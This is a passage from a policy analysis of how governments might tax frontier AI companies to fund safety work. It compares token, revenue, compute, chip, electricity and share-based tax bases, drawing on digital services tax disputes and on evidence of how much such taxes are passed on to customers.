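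In his first week back in office, in January 2025, Trump withdrew the United States from the part of the global negotiations that was meant to replace DSTs. Republicans in Congress also drafted a tax, known as Section 899 or the "revenge tax", on companies and investors from countries with DSTs. They dropped it in June 2025 after other governments agreed to exempt American companies from key parts of a separate global minimum tax.

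Some countries dropped their taxes under American pressure. India abolished its 2% levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024 and its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025. The first payments of Canada's 3% tax, covering revenue back to 2022, were due on June 30, 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on the Friday before the deadline, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, scrapped the tax that weekend to restart them. Britain kept its tax, although the government had considered changing it during trade talks with Washington. CCIA says Pakistan and New Zealand are among the other countries that have abandoned a tax or a plan for one, partly because of American opposition.

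The threats then grew. In August 2025 Trump promised "substantial additional tariffs" on countries with digital taxes or regulations (Coates, 2026, *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax*). The United States also began collecting written promises not to introduce a DST from countries that had none, including Switzerland and Argentina. In April 2026 Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" if it kept its tax. In June he threatened a 100% tariff on French wine, and then a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a DST. The second tariff would override existing trade deals. He threatened it a day after EU countries approved a deal capping most American tariffs on their goods at 15% (AFP, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on EU countries over digital services tax*).

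It is unclear how quickly Trump could carry out such a threat. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law, and the alternatives usually require lengthy investigations. But Swanson and Smialek point out in *Trump Threatens to Impose 100% Tariff on European Countries Over Tech Taxes* (2026) that the United States has already investigated France, Austria, Spain and Italy under Section 301, which could shorten the process. CCIA makes the same point about Britain. By late June Trump had not imposed the tariff on French wine.

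The pressure has still had some effect. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported that the new British government indicated in August that it might reconsider the tax, after the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, insisted that the threats were "not a bluff". The latest tariff proposals, from November 25, concern excess manufacturing capacity, not digital taxes, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). They include tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, and Britain is not among the economies investigated.

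American critics object that the high revenue thresholds in digital services taxes single out companies such as Google and Meta. A foreign levy on frontier AI developers would probably provoke the same complaint, because limiting it to the most capable models would single out OpenAI and Anthropic. Large Chinese developers might pay too, but only if they sold enough in the country imposing the levy. A lower threshold would bring in more local companies and make the levy look less discriminatory, but it would also tax start-ups that create little of the danger.

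Calling the levy a regulatory fee may not do much to prevent American retaliation. Trump's August 2025 threat covered digital regulation as well as taxes, and in July 2026 he announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU over its fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). A very small fee might still escape attention. Britain's online safety fee costs companies about a hundredth of what they would pay at the DST's rate.

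The trade-off looks unfavourable for a country like Britain, which would risk tariffs on tens of billions of pounds of exports for perhaps £69 million a year that it could raise through general taxation. The case is better for a government that already has a DST and is prepared to defend it, since extending the tax to AI companies might not make the dispute much worse. It might also give the government something to offer in trade talks. Tax experts interviewed for *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals* (Moroses, 2026) expected countries to give up their DSTs as part of wider agreements with Washington. But a tax that a government is ready to bargain away is a poor way to fund a safety agency, which would lose its income when the deal was signed.

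### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

An American government doesn't face foreign tariffs when it taxes American companies, but it can expect to be challenged in court. In 2021, Maryland passed the first state tax on digital advertising. It applies to companies with at least $100 million of worldwide revenue and $1 million of digital advertising revenue in the state. The rate rises with worldwide revenue, from 2.5% to 10% for companies with more than $15 billion. A company of that size with $50 million of digital advertising revenue in Maryland would owe $5 million. State analysts expected the tax to raise as much as $250 million in its first year.

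Subsidiaries of Comcast and Verizon argued that Maryland's digital advertising tax broke a federal law against discriminatory taxes on internet commerce and unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. A state trial court agreed in 2022. Maryland's highest court overturned that ruling in 2023 because the companies should have gone through the state's tax appeals process first. It did not decide whether the tax was lawful, and Maryland continued to collect it. The same federal law could hinder a state tax on chatbot subscriptions if the state did not tax similar services sold offline.

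Maryland also barred companies from passing on the tax through a separate fee or a line on the bill, although they could still raise their prices. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the ban violated the companies' freedom of speech, because it stopped them from telling customers that the tax was the reason for a higher price. A state that taxed AI companies should therefore expect its voters to see the tax itemised on their bills.

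## What the tax could be charged on: tokens, revenue, compute, electricity or shares

Digital services taxes mostly don't cover the sale of access to AI models, so a government that wants to tax AI companies needs a different tax base. It could tax tokens, AI revenue, compute, electricity or the companies' shares. The choice depends largely on who keeps the records and how easily a company could rearrange its business to pay less tax.

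### How the token tax became a bill

The idea began as a 3% tax on revenue, which Dario Amodei suggested in 2025. He wanted the money "redistributed in some way", according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

In May 2026 Tom Steyer, a billionaire then running for governor of California, proposed charging large technology companies "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed". The money would go into a state wealth fund that would pay for jobs, according to Common Dreams' *California Gov. Hopeful Steyer Proposes Fund to Guarantee Jobs for Workers*. Bloomberg Government noted that Steyer didn't name a rate, and the fraction would have to be very small. A tenth of a cent per token is $1,000 per million tokens, a hundred times the $10 price in the earlier example. Mark Cuban's proposal of less than 50 cents per million tokens is less than a twenty-thousandth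 of a cent per token.

Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, also argued for a token tax that month. He pointed out that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. On August 6 he introduced H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which went to two House committees. Like the bill to make CAISI permanent, it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

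Some technology executives support taxing tokens. Osmonbekov reported that Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots, and that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10% on its token use.

### The Casar bill's two calculations

The Casar bill would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend. Each company would calculate its tax in two ways and pay the larger amount. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill tracker's summary, describes the calculations:

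token-based tax = token rate × fair market value of the tokens processed

transaction-based tax = transaction rate × (payments for AI services + covered transactions with related companies)

The token rate starts at 2% and the transaction rate at 3%, so the token-based tax is larger only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times what the company earns from AI.

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion from AI services, so its transaction-based tax is $30 million. If the tokens it processes are worth $1.2 billion at market prices, its token-based tax is $24 million and it pays the larger amount, $30 million. If a popular free service brings the total value of its tokens to $2 billion, the token-based tax is $40 million and the developer pays that instead.

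In most cases the bill would work as a 3% tax on AI revenue, which is close to what Amodei suggested. The token calculation is a safeguard against companies that give AI away or sell it too cheaply. It could also matter for flat subscriptions. A customer who pays $200 a month but uses tokens worth $1,000 would add $6 to the revenue calculation and $20 to the token calculation.

Both calculations are percentages of a sum of money, so Congress wouldn't need to change the rates whenever token prices fell. But the tax authority would have to determine a token's fair market value. Developers sell the same tokens at list price, at a bulk discount and through subscriptions, and would presumably argue for the lowest of these prices.

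Both rates depend on U-4, an official unemployment measure that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. The rates are 2% and 3% until U-4 passes 5.0%, and then rise with it according to a formula. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. PRIA's summary also mentions exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses.

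Linking the tax rate to unemployment makes sense for this bill because all the revenue would pay for a new federal jobs programme, which needs more money when more people are out of work. It would make little sense for a safety levy, because the rate would rise in a recession unrelated to AI and stay at its minimum if AI became much more dangerous while most people still had jobs. A safety levy could use the same two calculations with fixed rates.

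In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a statement from Rep. Greg Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth said the tax would raise little revenue if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs. Three percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue is about $2.7 billion a year by the earlier estimate, which is a lot for a safety agency, though it may be little for a national jobs programme.

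### What 50 cents per million tokens would do

Cuban's tax is a fixed sum per token, so its effect depends heavily on the price of the model. Suppose the insurance office sends off 1,000 claims of 8,000 tokens each and gets back summaries of 1,000 tokens each. At late-2025 list prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, cost 10 cents and 40 cents. At the full 50 cents, the tax would be:

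| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 1,000 summaries before tax | $65.00 | $1.20 |
| Tax on 9 million tokens | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Price increase if the customer pays the tax | 7% | 375% |

The cheap model would become almost five times as expensive, while the price of the more capable one would hardly change. These prices are a year old, but the pattern will hold as long as small models cost far less than large ones. A safety tax should instead fall more heavily on the most capable models, because the danger comes mainly from them. A 3% tax would raise both prices by the same proportion, adding $1.95 to the bill for the more capable model and about 4 cents to the bill for the cheap one.

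A token tax can be a heavy tax on the industry even at a rate that looks tiny per token. At 50 cents per million tokens, the government would have to tax 20 quadrillion tokens a year to raise the $10 billion that Cuban expected. That $10 billion equals 11% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, although other providers would pay part of it.

### Checking the token count

A tax on tokens requires someone to check how many were used. The AI company has a reason to overstate the number to customers, who pay by the token, and to understate it to the tax authority. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that the cloud provider keep the records, because the model runs on its computers. The provider would check the AI company's figures in up to three stages.

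Enforcement of a token tax would start with a black-box audit, which compares the reported tokens with independent usage logs but doesn't look inside the model. If the audit failed, the provider would apply a norm rate based on the average number of tokens that type of model uses per request. The norm rate is an idea taken from Norway's taxation of oil companies. If the norm were 2,000 tokens per request, a company that reported 10 million requests but only 8 billion tokens would pay tax on 20 billion tokens.

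If the norm rate failed too, the company would have to show outside auditors how its model produced the output. Irwin and colleagues call this a white-box audit and propose it only as a last resort, partly because it could expose the company's intellectual property. They acknowledge that black-box audits and norm rates are still unsolved problems, so a government that introduced the tax today would have to rely on white-box audits.

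Hidden reasoning is one of the main obstacles to checking token counts. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user never sees most of this text. If a model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 200-token answer, an auditor who could see only the answer would miss 96% of the tokens. Irwin and colleagues hope researchers will learn to estimate the hidden part from the question and the answer. They also suggest secure hardware that could confirm the count while the model runs.

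Norm rates would be hard to set for the same reason. A model may need a few hundred tokens to answer a simple question and millions to write a large program. An average across both tasks would be far too high for the question and far too low for the program.

Another problem is that developers use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens, so the same sentence might be 20 tokens for one model and 25 for another. The count also depends on the language. Even a single tokenizer can divide the same text in several valid ways, so a company could report the lowest count. Under a fixed charge per token like Cuban's, a developer that packed twice as much text into each token would halve its tax. Irwin and colleagues see little problem with differences between tokenizers, because they expect more efficient ones to save energy, but they would set separate norm rates for different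 languages.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would tax AI usage according to the data that AI generates (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026), so it would not depend on tokenizers. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data. That is roughly 1,700 words of English text. A short video could be thousands of units, while the answer to a hard mathematical problem might fit into one unit after hours of computation. The number of bytes is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how much computing a company did.

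A company could also avoid a tax on token sales by running its own model. The insurance office could download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on its own machines. There would be no sale, no token bill and no cloud provider to keep the logs. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware, with reports on how companies use them. The register might help identify a firm with thousands of chips, but it would probably miss a small model running on an ordinary office computer.

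Cuban would exempt such use. Under the Casar bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Casar's office. The tax authority would have to work out why the company installed the model. If a clerk retires and the insurance office doesn't hire a replacement, the office could say it had planned to shrink anyway.

Most of these checks are unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, as Irwin and colleagues propose. At a rate of 10%, a company that charges a consumer $1,000 for tokens owes $100, whether the bill covers 100 million tokens or 200 million. The tax authority can compare the company's accounts with the payments the company received. It needs the token count only if the tax is a fixed amount per token, or if a company gives tokens away or sells them together with something else.

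The scheme also has a gap when the AI company and the cloud provider are the same firm. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined company, but a company like Google would then be auditing itself. They accept that the system would be expensive to run, but reply that governments could lose far more revenue if AI replaced workers. That argument works for a tax meant to replace a large part of wage taxation, but is much weaker for a 0.1% levy that raises $91 million a year.

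### Separating AI revenue from other revenue

Revenue is easy to audit when a company sells little besides AI. Anthropic and OpenAI already record their sales, and their business customers have matching invoices. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are harder to tax this way because they often bundle AI with other products.

Suppose an office software package costs $30 a month with an AI assistant and $22 without it. By subtraction, the assistant accounts for $8 of the price. But if the company also sells the assistant separately for $20, it could divide the $30 in proportion to the separate prices of $22 and $20, which assigns $14.29 to AI. This is generally the preferred method under accounting rules. At a 3% tax, the company would owe 24 cents by subtraction and 43 cents by proportion, so the law should specify the method. If the company later stopped selling the package without AI, the tax authority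 would have to estimate what that version would cost.

A search engine has no customer price to divide, because advertisers pay for the service. When an AI-written summary appears above the links, the government could tax all the advertising revenue from that page, none of it or a share. It could base the share on the cost of producing the summary, but this would be fairly arbitrary, since that cost is a poor guide to how many adverts the summary helps to sell. Kelly's bill would avoid the need to set a share by taxing digital advertising revenue at 5%, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The tax would also apply to adverts that have nothing to do with AI.

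Large cloud contracts give companies the most room to shift revenue away from AI. Suppose a customer buys storage with a list price of $80 million and AI services with a list price of $40 million, and negotiates a total of $100 million. If the provider splits the $20 million discount in proportion to list price, AI accounts for $33.3 million, and a 3% tax on AI revenue comes to $1 million. If the provider applies the whole discount to AI, the tax falls to $600,000, even though the customer pays the same total.

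The Casar bill would recover part of the difference. If fair market value means list price, the provider would owe 2% of $40 million, or $800,000, under the token calculation. The tax authority would need to know how many tokens the contract covered, so the customer's usage records would matter. Setting both rates at 3% would remove the incentive to shift the discount, but would also tax everyone at list price, including customers with genuine discounts.

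A tax on revenue also misses AI that a company uses but doesn't sell. If a lab kept its most capable model for its own research, it would owe nothing on that model's work. Kelly's third tax, 50% of "excess profits", would miss this too, and would raise nothing from a lab that makes a loss.

### Compute that no customer buys

A tax on the tokens that customers buy would miss most of Anthropic's compute spending. Gan calculates from the company's registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of this spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73% in the latter period, went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

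The 73% is not all training, because free users and Anthropic's own staff mostly use finished models. The figure may also differ at other labs. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Still, people who want to slow the development of more capable models have good reason to prefer a tax on compute.

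The most direct way to tax compute is by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses for training. An auditor can estimate this number by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of their maximum, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

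The tax authority could check the number of chips against purchase records and the running time against electricity bills. The 40% is harder to check because it comes from the developer's own logs, and a developer that reported 30% instead would cut its tax by a quarter. The law would also have to define an operation. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second when they use less precise numbers, so a developer could owe twice as much tax for the same time on the same machines.

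Training can also resemble inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to practice problems, and the developer adjusts it towards the better ones. Producing the answers can take most of the computing and looks much like serving customers. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but adds that safety research is harder to distinguish from research that makes models more capable. A compute tax that exempted safety research would therefore give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research, as a tax credit would.

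Irwin and colleagues think a FLOP tax may be easier to audit than a token tax, but they object that FLOP are a poor measure of AI's economic effect. If a developer generates the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, its FLOP tax halves although the output replaces just as much human work. They would welcome a combination of the two taxes. Their objection is a good argument against using a FLOP tax to replace lost taxes on wages, but it matters less for a tax on frontier training. With greater efficiency, however, a given amount of training compute would produce a more capable model each year, so the government would have to keep raising the rate or lowering the threshold.

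### Rented compute and chips

A tax on rented compute would be much simpler to collect, because cloud providers already bill customers for it. If all of Anthropic's $18.8 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in the first nine months of 2026 was rent, a 10% tax would have cost it nearly $1.9 billion. But companies that use their own data centres, such as Google, would not pay it. SpaceX could train Grok on its own machines tax-free, while customers renting machines from SpaceX would pay the tax.

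Labs that rent chips would have a strong reason to avoid the tax, for example by buying the chips and renting only the building, or by merging with their supplier. The tax would then raise less money and leave fewer, larger companies doing frontier training, and it might not reduce compute use.

A government could close the gap by taxing companies that own their chips on what it would have cost to rent the same compute. American states do something similar with use taxes, which buyers owe on goods they bought elsewhere without paying sales tax. The rental market would provide prices for common chips and for the chips Google designs, which it also rents out. The tax authority would still need each owner's records of how much compute it used.

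Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a tax that Senator Ron Wyden has drafted on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States. This tax has the same problem, because a data centre that serves only its owner may have no receipts of its own. The law would need a rule for assigning receipts to it.

A tax on chips would cover both rented and owned machines, because companies would pay it before installing the chips. A handful of firms design most of the advanced AI chips, and customs officials already record imports. Google has its own chips made, so the tax should apply to a chip's import or first use, not just its sale.

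A chip tax would be the same whatever the buyer did with the chip. Companies would pay nothing on chips they already own, and they could avoid the tax on new ones by putting them in data centres abroad and using them over the internet. A tax that applied only above a certain performance level would encourage manufacturers to design chips just below it. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 chip to China in 2022, Nvidia produced the A800, a version whose slower connections to other chips kept it outside the rules.

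### Electricity

Electricity is probably the easiest base to measure, because utilities already meter how much data centres use. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Warren has proposed an excise tax tied to data centres' energy consumption, so that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". Warren wants the tax to help households with rising electricity bills. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have already approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, apparently the first of its kind in the United States.

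A bill introduced by Representative Andrea Salinas would tax data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reported. Raising that much would require taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated American data centres used in 2023. Consumption has grown since then, so the tax would probably raise more than Salinas expects.

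At this rate the tax would barely slow scaling. A data centre that used one gigawatt all year would owe about $88 million, compared with the tens of billions of dollars it costs to build and equip one. A rate ten times higher still might not stop a leading lab, but it would make data centres unattractive for many ordinary businesses.

An electricity meter also doesn't measure AI separately from other computing. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity a search engine uses should count as AI-related, since its results indirectly produce data for training models. It would be simplest to tax all of a data centre's electricity, but that would also tax video streaming, banking and email. Exempting these services would require measuring how much compute each one used, which would remove electricity's main advantage as a tax base.

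The choice of what to tax also affects how companies respond. A tax on electricity use encourages them to use more efficient chips and models. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on reserved capacity, the power a data centre books in advance, would instead encourage companies to forecast their demand accurately. Ohio already makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This is an electricity charge, not a tax, but it shows that utilities can bill for reserved capacity.

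Companies could avoid a tax on electricity sales by generating their own power with on-site gas turbines, so the law would have to cover power from any source. They could also build elsewhere, which is a serious problem for a tax in a single state.

### Shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, released in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on companies that receive at least $200 million a year from AI. The shares would go into a public fund, giving the government half the ownership of each company. Osmonbekov mentions OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as targets, but the bill covers AI data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Whether an AI service is covered depends on how much computing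 power was used to train its model.

A company with 100 million shares could meet the bill's aim by issuing another 100 million to the fund. It wouldn't pay any cash, so the tax would work even on a lab that makes a loss. The tax authority would only need an accurate list of the company's shares. It wouldn't have to value a private company, which is one of the hardest parts of taxing wealth.

The tax would apply 90 days after the bill became law, or within 90 days of a company later meeting the definition, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. A start-up with $199 million of AI receipts would owe nothing, but would have to give up half of its shares if those receipts reached $200 million. Some companies would presumably split up or postpone sales to stay below $200 million.

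Sanders's bill would require companies with other businesses to separate their AI operations so that the tax applied only to those, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. This would be a drastic solution to the problem of bundled revenue. Google would have to decide whether its search engine belonged to the AI business, and it could try to keep its most valuable assets in the untaxed business. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes the bill as creating an entirely new regulatory regime for the technology industry.

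The fund would pay out 5% of its average market value each year, which Sanders estimates at about $1,000 per person. For 340 million people that is $340 billion a year, so the fund would need to hold shares worth $6.8 trillion, and the companies would have to be worth twice that. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. If the companies paid annual dividends of 1% of their value, the fund would receive $68 billion, or $200 per person.

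The fund might slow scaling if it pushed for higher dividends, which would leave the companies less money for compute. The share transfer itself wouldn't make the next training run more expensive, because a company would owe the same number of shares whether or not it went ahead. The fund's votes could matter more. The bill's findings mention giving the public "a seat at the table" to ensure that AI is developed safely, according to the text from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. A government that owned half of a lab might use its votes to delay a dangerous model. But its income would also depend on the lab's success, so it might be as keen as private shareholders to go ahead.

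### How the bases compare

A percentage of AI revenue looks best for a modest safety levy, with the tax calculated from tokens for free services and artificially cheap bundles. To slow development of the most capable models, a government would do better to tax training compute directly, whether the developer rents or owns the machines. The ratings below are rough and assume a national tax at a moderate rate.

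| Tax base | Revenue | Reach into frontier training | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, fixed charge | Medium to high, but sensitive to the rate | Low: misses training and burdens cheap models most | Low: hidden reasoning, tokenizers and self-hosting |
| AI revenue, percentage | High | Low: only through the lab's income | High for labs that sell only AI, medium for bundles |
| Training compute (FLOP) | Low to medium: few taxpayers | High | Medium: depends partly on the developer's logs |
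| Rented compute | Medium to high | Medium: misses companies with their own data centres | High |
| Chips | High while companies keep building | Medium: covers all uses of new chips | High at import, low afterwards |
| Electricity | Medium | Low: training and other uses pay the same | High, unless the law exempts uses other than AI |
| Shares, one-time transfer | Very high in value, but slow to produce cash | Low, unless the government uses its votes | High for pure AI companies, low for mixed ones |

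## Who would bear the cost

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would legally owe a 3% tax on AI revenue, but they could recover some or all of it by charging customers more. They could also pay less for compute or leave their investors with lower returns. Economists measure the effect on customers by the pass-through, which is the price increase as a share of the tax per unit. If a tax of 50 cents raises a price by 40 cents, the pass-through is 80%.

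Nobody has yet measured pass-through for a tax on AI. Irwin and colleagues say economists still need to model it for a token tax. For now, the best guides are standard economic theory and evidence from digital services taxes.

### How much of a tax reaches the price

In a competitive market, pass-through depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers cut the amount they offer when the price they keep falls by 1%.

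Suppose a government adds a small tax equal to 1% of the price, and the price to buyers rises by x%. Buyers reduce their purchases by x times the demand elasticity. Sellers keep (1 − x)% less, so they reduce what they offer by (1 − x) times the supply elasticity. The two reductions have to match, or there would be a shortage or a glut:

x × demand elasticity = (1 − x) × supply elasticity

Solving for x gives the pass-through:

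pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear 75% of the tax. If sellers can produce any amount at the same cost per unit, the supply elasticity is infinite and buyers bear all of it, because competition has pushed the price down to cost and sellers would lose money if they absorbed any of the tax.

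A single seller is different because it chooses its own price. Suppose one company sells an AI service, and price = 100 − quantity. If an extra unit costs nothing to supply, the company earns most by charging 50 and selling 50 units, which brings in 2,500. A 5% revenue tax takes 125. The company still charges 50, because the price that maximises its revenue also maximises 95% of its revenue, so it bears the whole tax.

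Now suppose each unit costs the company 40. Without the tax, the most profitable price is 70, halfway between 40 and 100. With the tax, the company keeps 95% of the price but still pays the full cost, so it sets its price as if the cost had risen to 40 ÷ 0.95, or 42.11. The new price is 71.05, halfway between 42.11 and 100. The tax on each unit is 3.55 and the price has risen by 1.05, so buyers bear roughly 30% of the tax.

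| Market | Cost per unit | Price before tax | Price after tax | Tax per unit | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single seller | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2.50 | 0% |
| Single seller | 40 | 70 | 71.05 | 3.55 | 30% |
| Single seller | 80 | 90 | 92.11 | 4.61 | 46% |
| Perfect competition | 40 | 40 | 42.11 | 2.11 | 100% |

The results for a single seller depend on demand being a straight line. If a 1% price rise always reduced sales by about 2%, a single seller with a unit cost of 40 would charge 80 before the tax and 84.21 after it, and buyers would bear the full 4.21. We rarely know the shape of demand well enough to tell whether buyers would bear 30% or 100% of the tax, so theory can't give a firm answer for a company with market power.

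A company can also lose a lot even when it passes on part of the tax. In the example with a cost of 40 and straight-line demand, the tax raises 103, but the company's profit falls by 104, from 900 to 796, because it also sells fewer units. Buyers lose another 31. A profit tax of about 11% would raise the same 103 without changing the price, since the most profitable price is the same whatever share of the profit the company keeps. But it would raise nothing from a lab that makes no profit.

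### Why AI should pass on more than advertising

Online advertising is close to the zero-cost example, because showing one more advert costs a search engine almost nothing. An AI company has to run expensive chips for every answer it sells, so a tax on its revenue should raise its prices by more.

How much more is unclear. Gan calculated that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the same share applied to the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in nine months, serving those customers cost at most about $5 billion, or 15% of revenue. For a single seller facing linear demand, the pass-through would be about half of that percentage, or only around 8%.

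That is probably too low. When chips are scarce, the real cost of serving a customer includes what the company could have earned by using the chips for something else. Anthropic also has competitors. The market for open-weight models is closer to perfect competition, since any company can rent chips and sell access to the same model. Those sellers would have to pass on nearly all of the tax.

### Markets with two groups of customers

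Many digital companies serve two groups that attract each other. Shoppers use a marketplace because it has many sellers, and sellers join because it has many shoppers. A tax on what one group pays can therefore change how the company treats the other.

A free chatbot might earn $2 a month per user from adverts and spend $1.50 answering that user's questions. A 5% tax on advertising revenue would cost the company 10 cents, a fifth of its 50-cent margin. The company might respond by showing more adverts, limiting the number of questions or pushing users towards a subscription that the tax doesn't cover. Users would then bear part of the tax even though the chatbot is free.

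*Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) found no evidence that Amazon responded to digital services taxes (DSTs) by cutting sellers' fees and making more money from Prime, its membership scheme for shoppers. A model by Kind and colleagues suggests that it could, since a platform may respond to a tax on one group of users by earning more from the other, and lower fees would attract more sellers. Amazon changed its Prime fees in August 2022 in France, Spain, Italy and Britain, but it did so at the same time in Germany, which has no DST.

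### What the technology companies announced

Amazon announced that sellers would pay. On August 1, 2019, shortly after France passed its tax, the company told sellers that fees on its French site would rise by 3% from October, according to Tax Notes' *Amazon Hikes Seller Fees in Wake of French Digital Tax* (2019). It also announced a 2% increase in British seller fees from September 2020, according to Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax?* In October 2024 it replaced these increases with a separate "digital services fee", described in Amazon's *Change to digital services tax charges from October 1*.

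Google began adding surcharges to advertisers' bills in November 2020, according to its *Jurisdiction-specific surcharges*. Meta told advertisers that it had been absorbing digital taxes but would charge "location fees" from July 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe’s Digital Taxes* (2026). Social Media Today lists the rates.

| Country | Tax | Google Ads surcharge | Amazon's charge to local sellers | Meta, from July 2026 |
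|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% from November 2020 | None announced | 5% |
| Britain | 2% | 2% from November 2020 | 2% from September 2020 | 2% |
| France | 3% | 2% from May 2021 | 3% from October 2019 | 3% |
| Italy | 3% | 2%, then 2.5% from July 2024 | 3% as a separate fee from October 2024 | 3% |
| Spain | 3% | 2%, then 3% from July 2024 | 3% as a separate fee from October 2024 | 3% |

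Google charged less than the tax rate in France, Italy and, at first, Spain, and said the surcharges covered "part of the cost". It is now closing this gap in Display & Video 360, its tool for buying adverts across the web, where the French and Italian surcharges will both be 3% from January 1, 2027, according to Google's *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360*.

Surcharges have also fallen when governments cut or dropped their taxes. Google stopped charging its 2.5% Canadian fee on July 1, 2025, just after Canada scrapped its tax. Google will also halve its Turkish surcharge in Display & Video 360 to 2.25% in January 2027. Turkey had already cut its tax from 7.5% to 5%, and Apple adjusted its payments to app developers there as a result, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple updates App Store pricing and developer payouts across multiple markets*.

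In France, Italy and Britain, Apple passed the tax on to app developers instead of customers. In 2020 it kept App Store prices there unchanged but subtracted the new taxes before calculating developers' payments, 9to5Mac reported. In Turkey, where the tax was much higher, Apple raised prices for customers. When the effective rate of the Italian tax changed in 2021, developers' payments there went up, according to MacRumors' *Apple Decreasing App Store Prices in the UK, South Africa, and Many* (2021).

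### Why a surcharge doesn't show who pays

A company can present the tax as a line on a customer's bill, but we can't tell from that line what the customer would have paid without the tax.

Google, for example, sells many online adverts by auction, so advertisers can offset its 5% surcharge by bidding less. Suppose a shoe shop is willing to pay €1 for a click from someone in Austria. With the surcharge, it can bid 95.2 cents and still pay €1 in total. If every advertiser does this and the number of advertising slots stays the same, the same adverts appear and advertisers spend as much as before. Google receives €1, sends 5 cents to the Austrian government and so bears the whole tax, even though the surcharge appears on the shop's bill.

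Some advertisers won't adjust their bids and will pay more. Lassmann and colleagues, cited by Langenmayr and Muddasani, found in Facebook data that companies pass corporate taxes on through advertising prices. So advertisers probably bear some of the digital services tax (DST) as well, but nobody can work out their share from Google's surcharge.

Companies can also raise prices without adding a surcharge, as they could under Maryland's billing rule. For several years before October 2024, Amazon included the tax in its ordinary fees.

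### What governments have found

The British review of the digital services tax noted some price rises but didn't estimate how much of the tax companies had passed on. The UK government said it had no data suggesting a significant effect on online advertising as a whole. It pointed out that the market grew by 41% in 2021, to £23.5 billion, and exceeded £35 billion in 2024. This growth is weak evidence about who paid, because advertisers can spend more every year and still bear all of a 2% tax.

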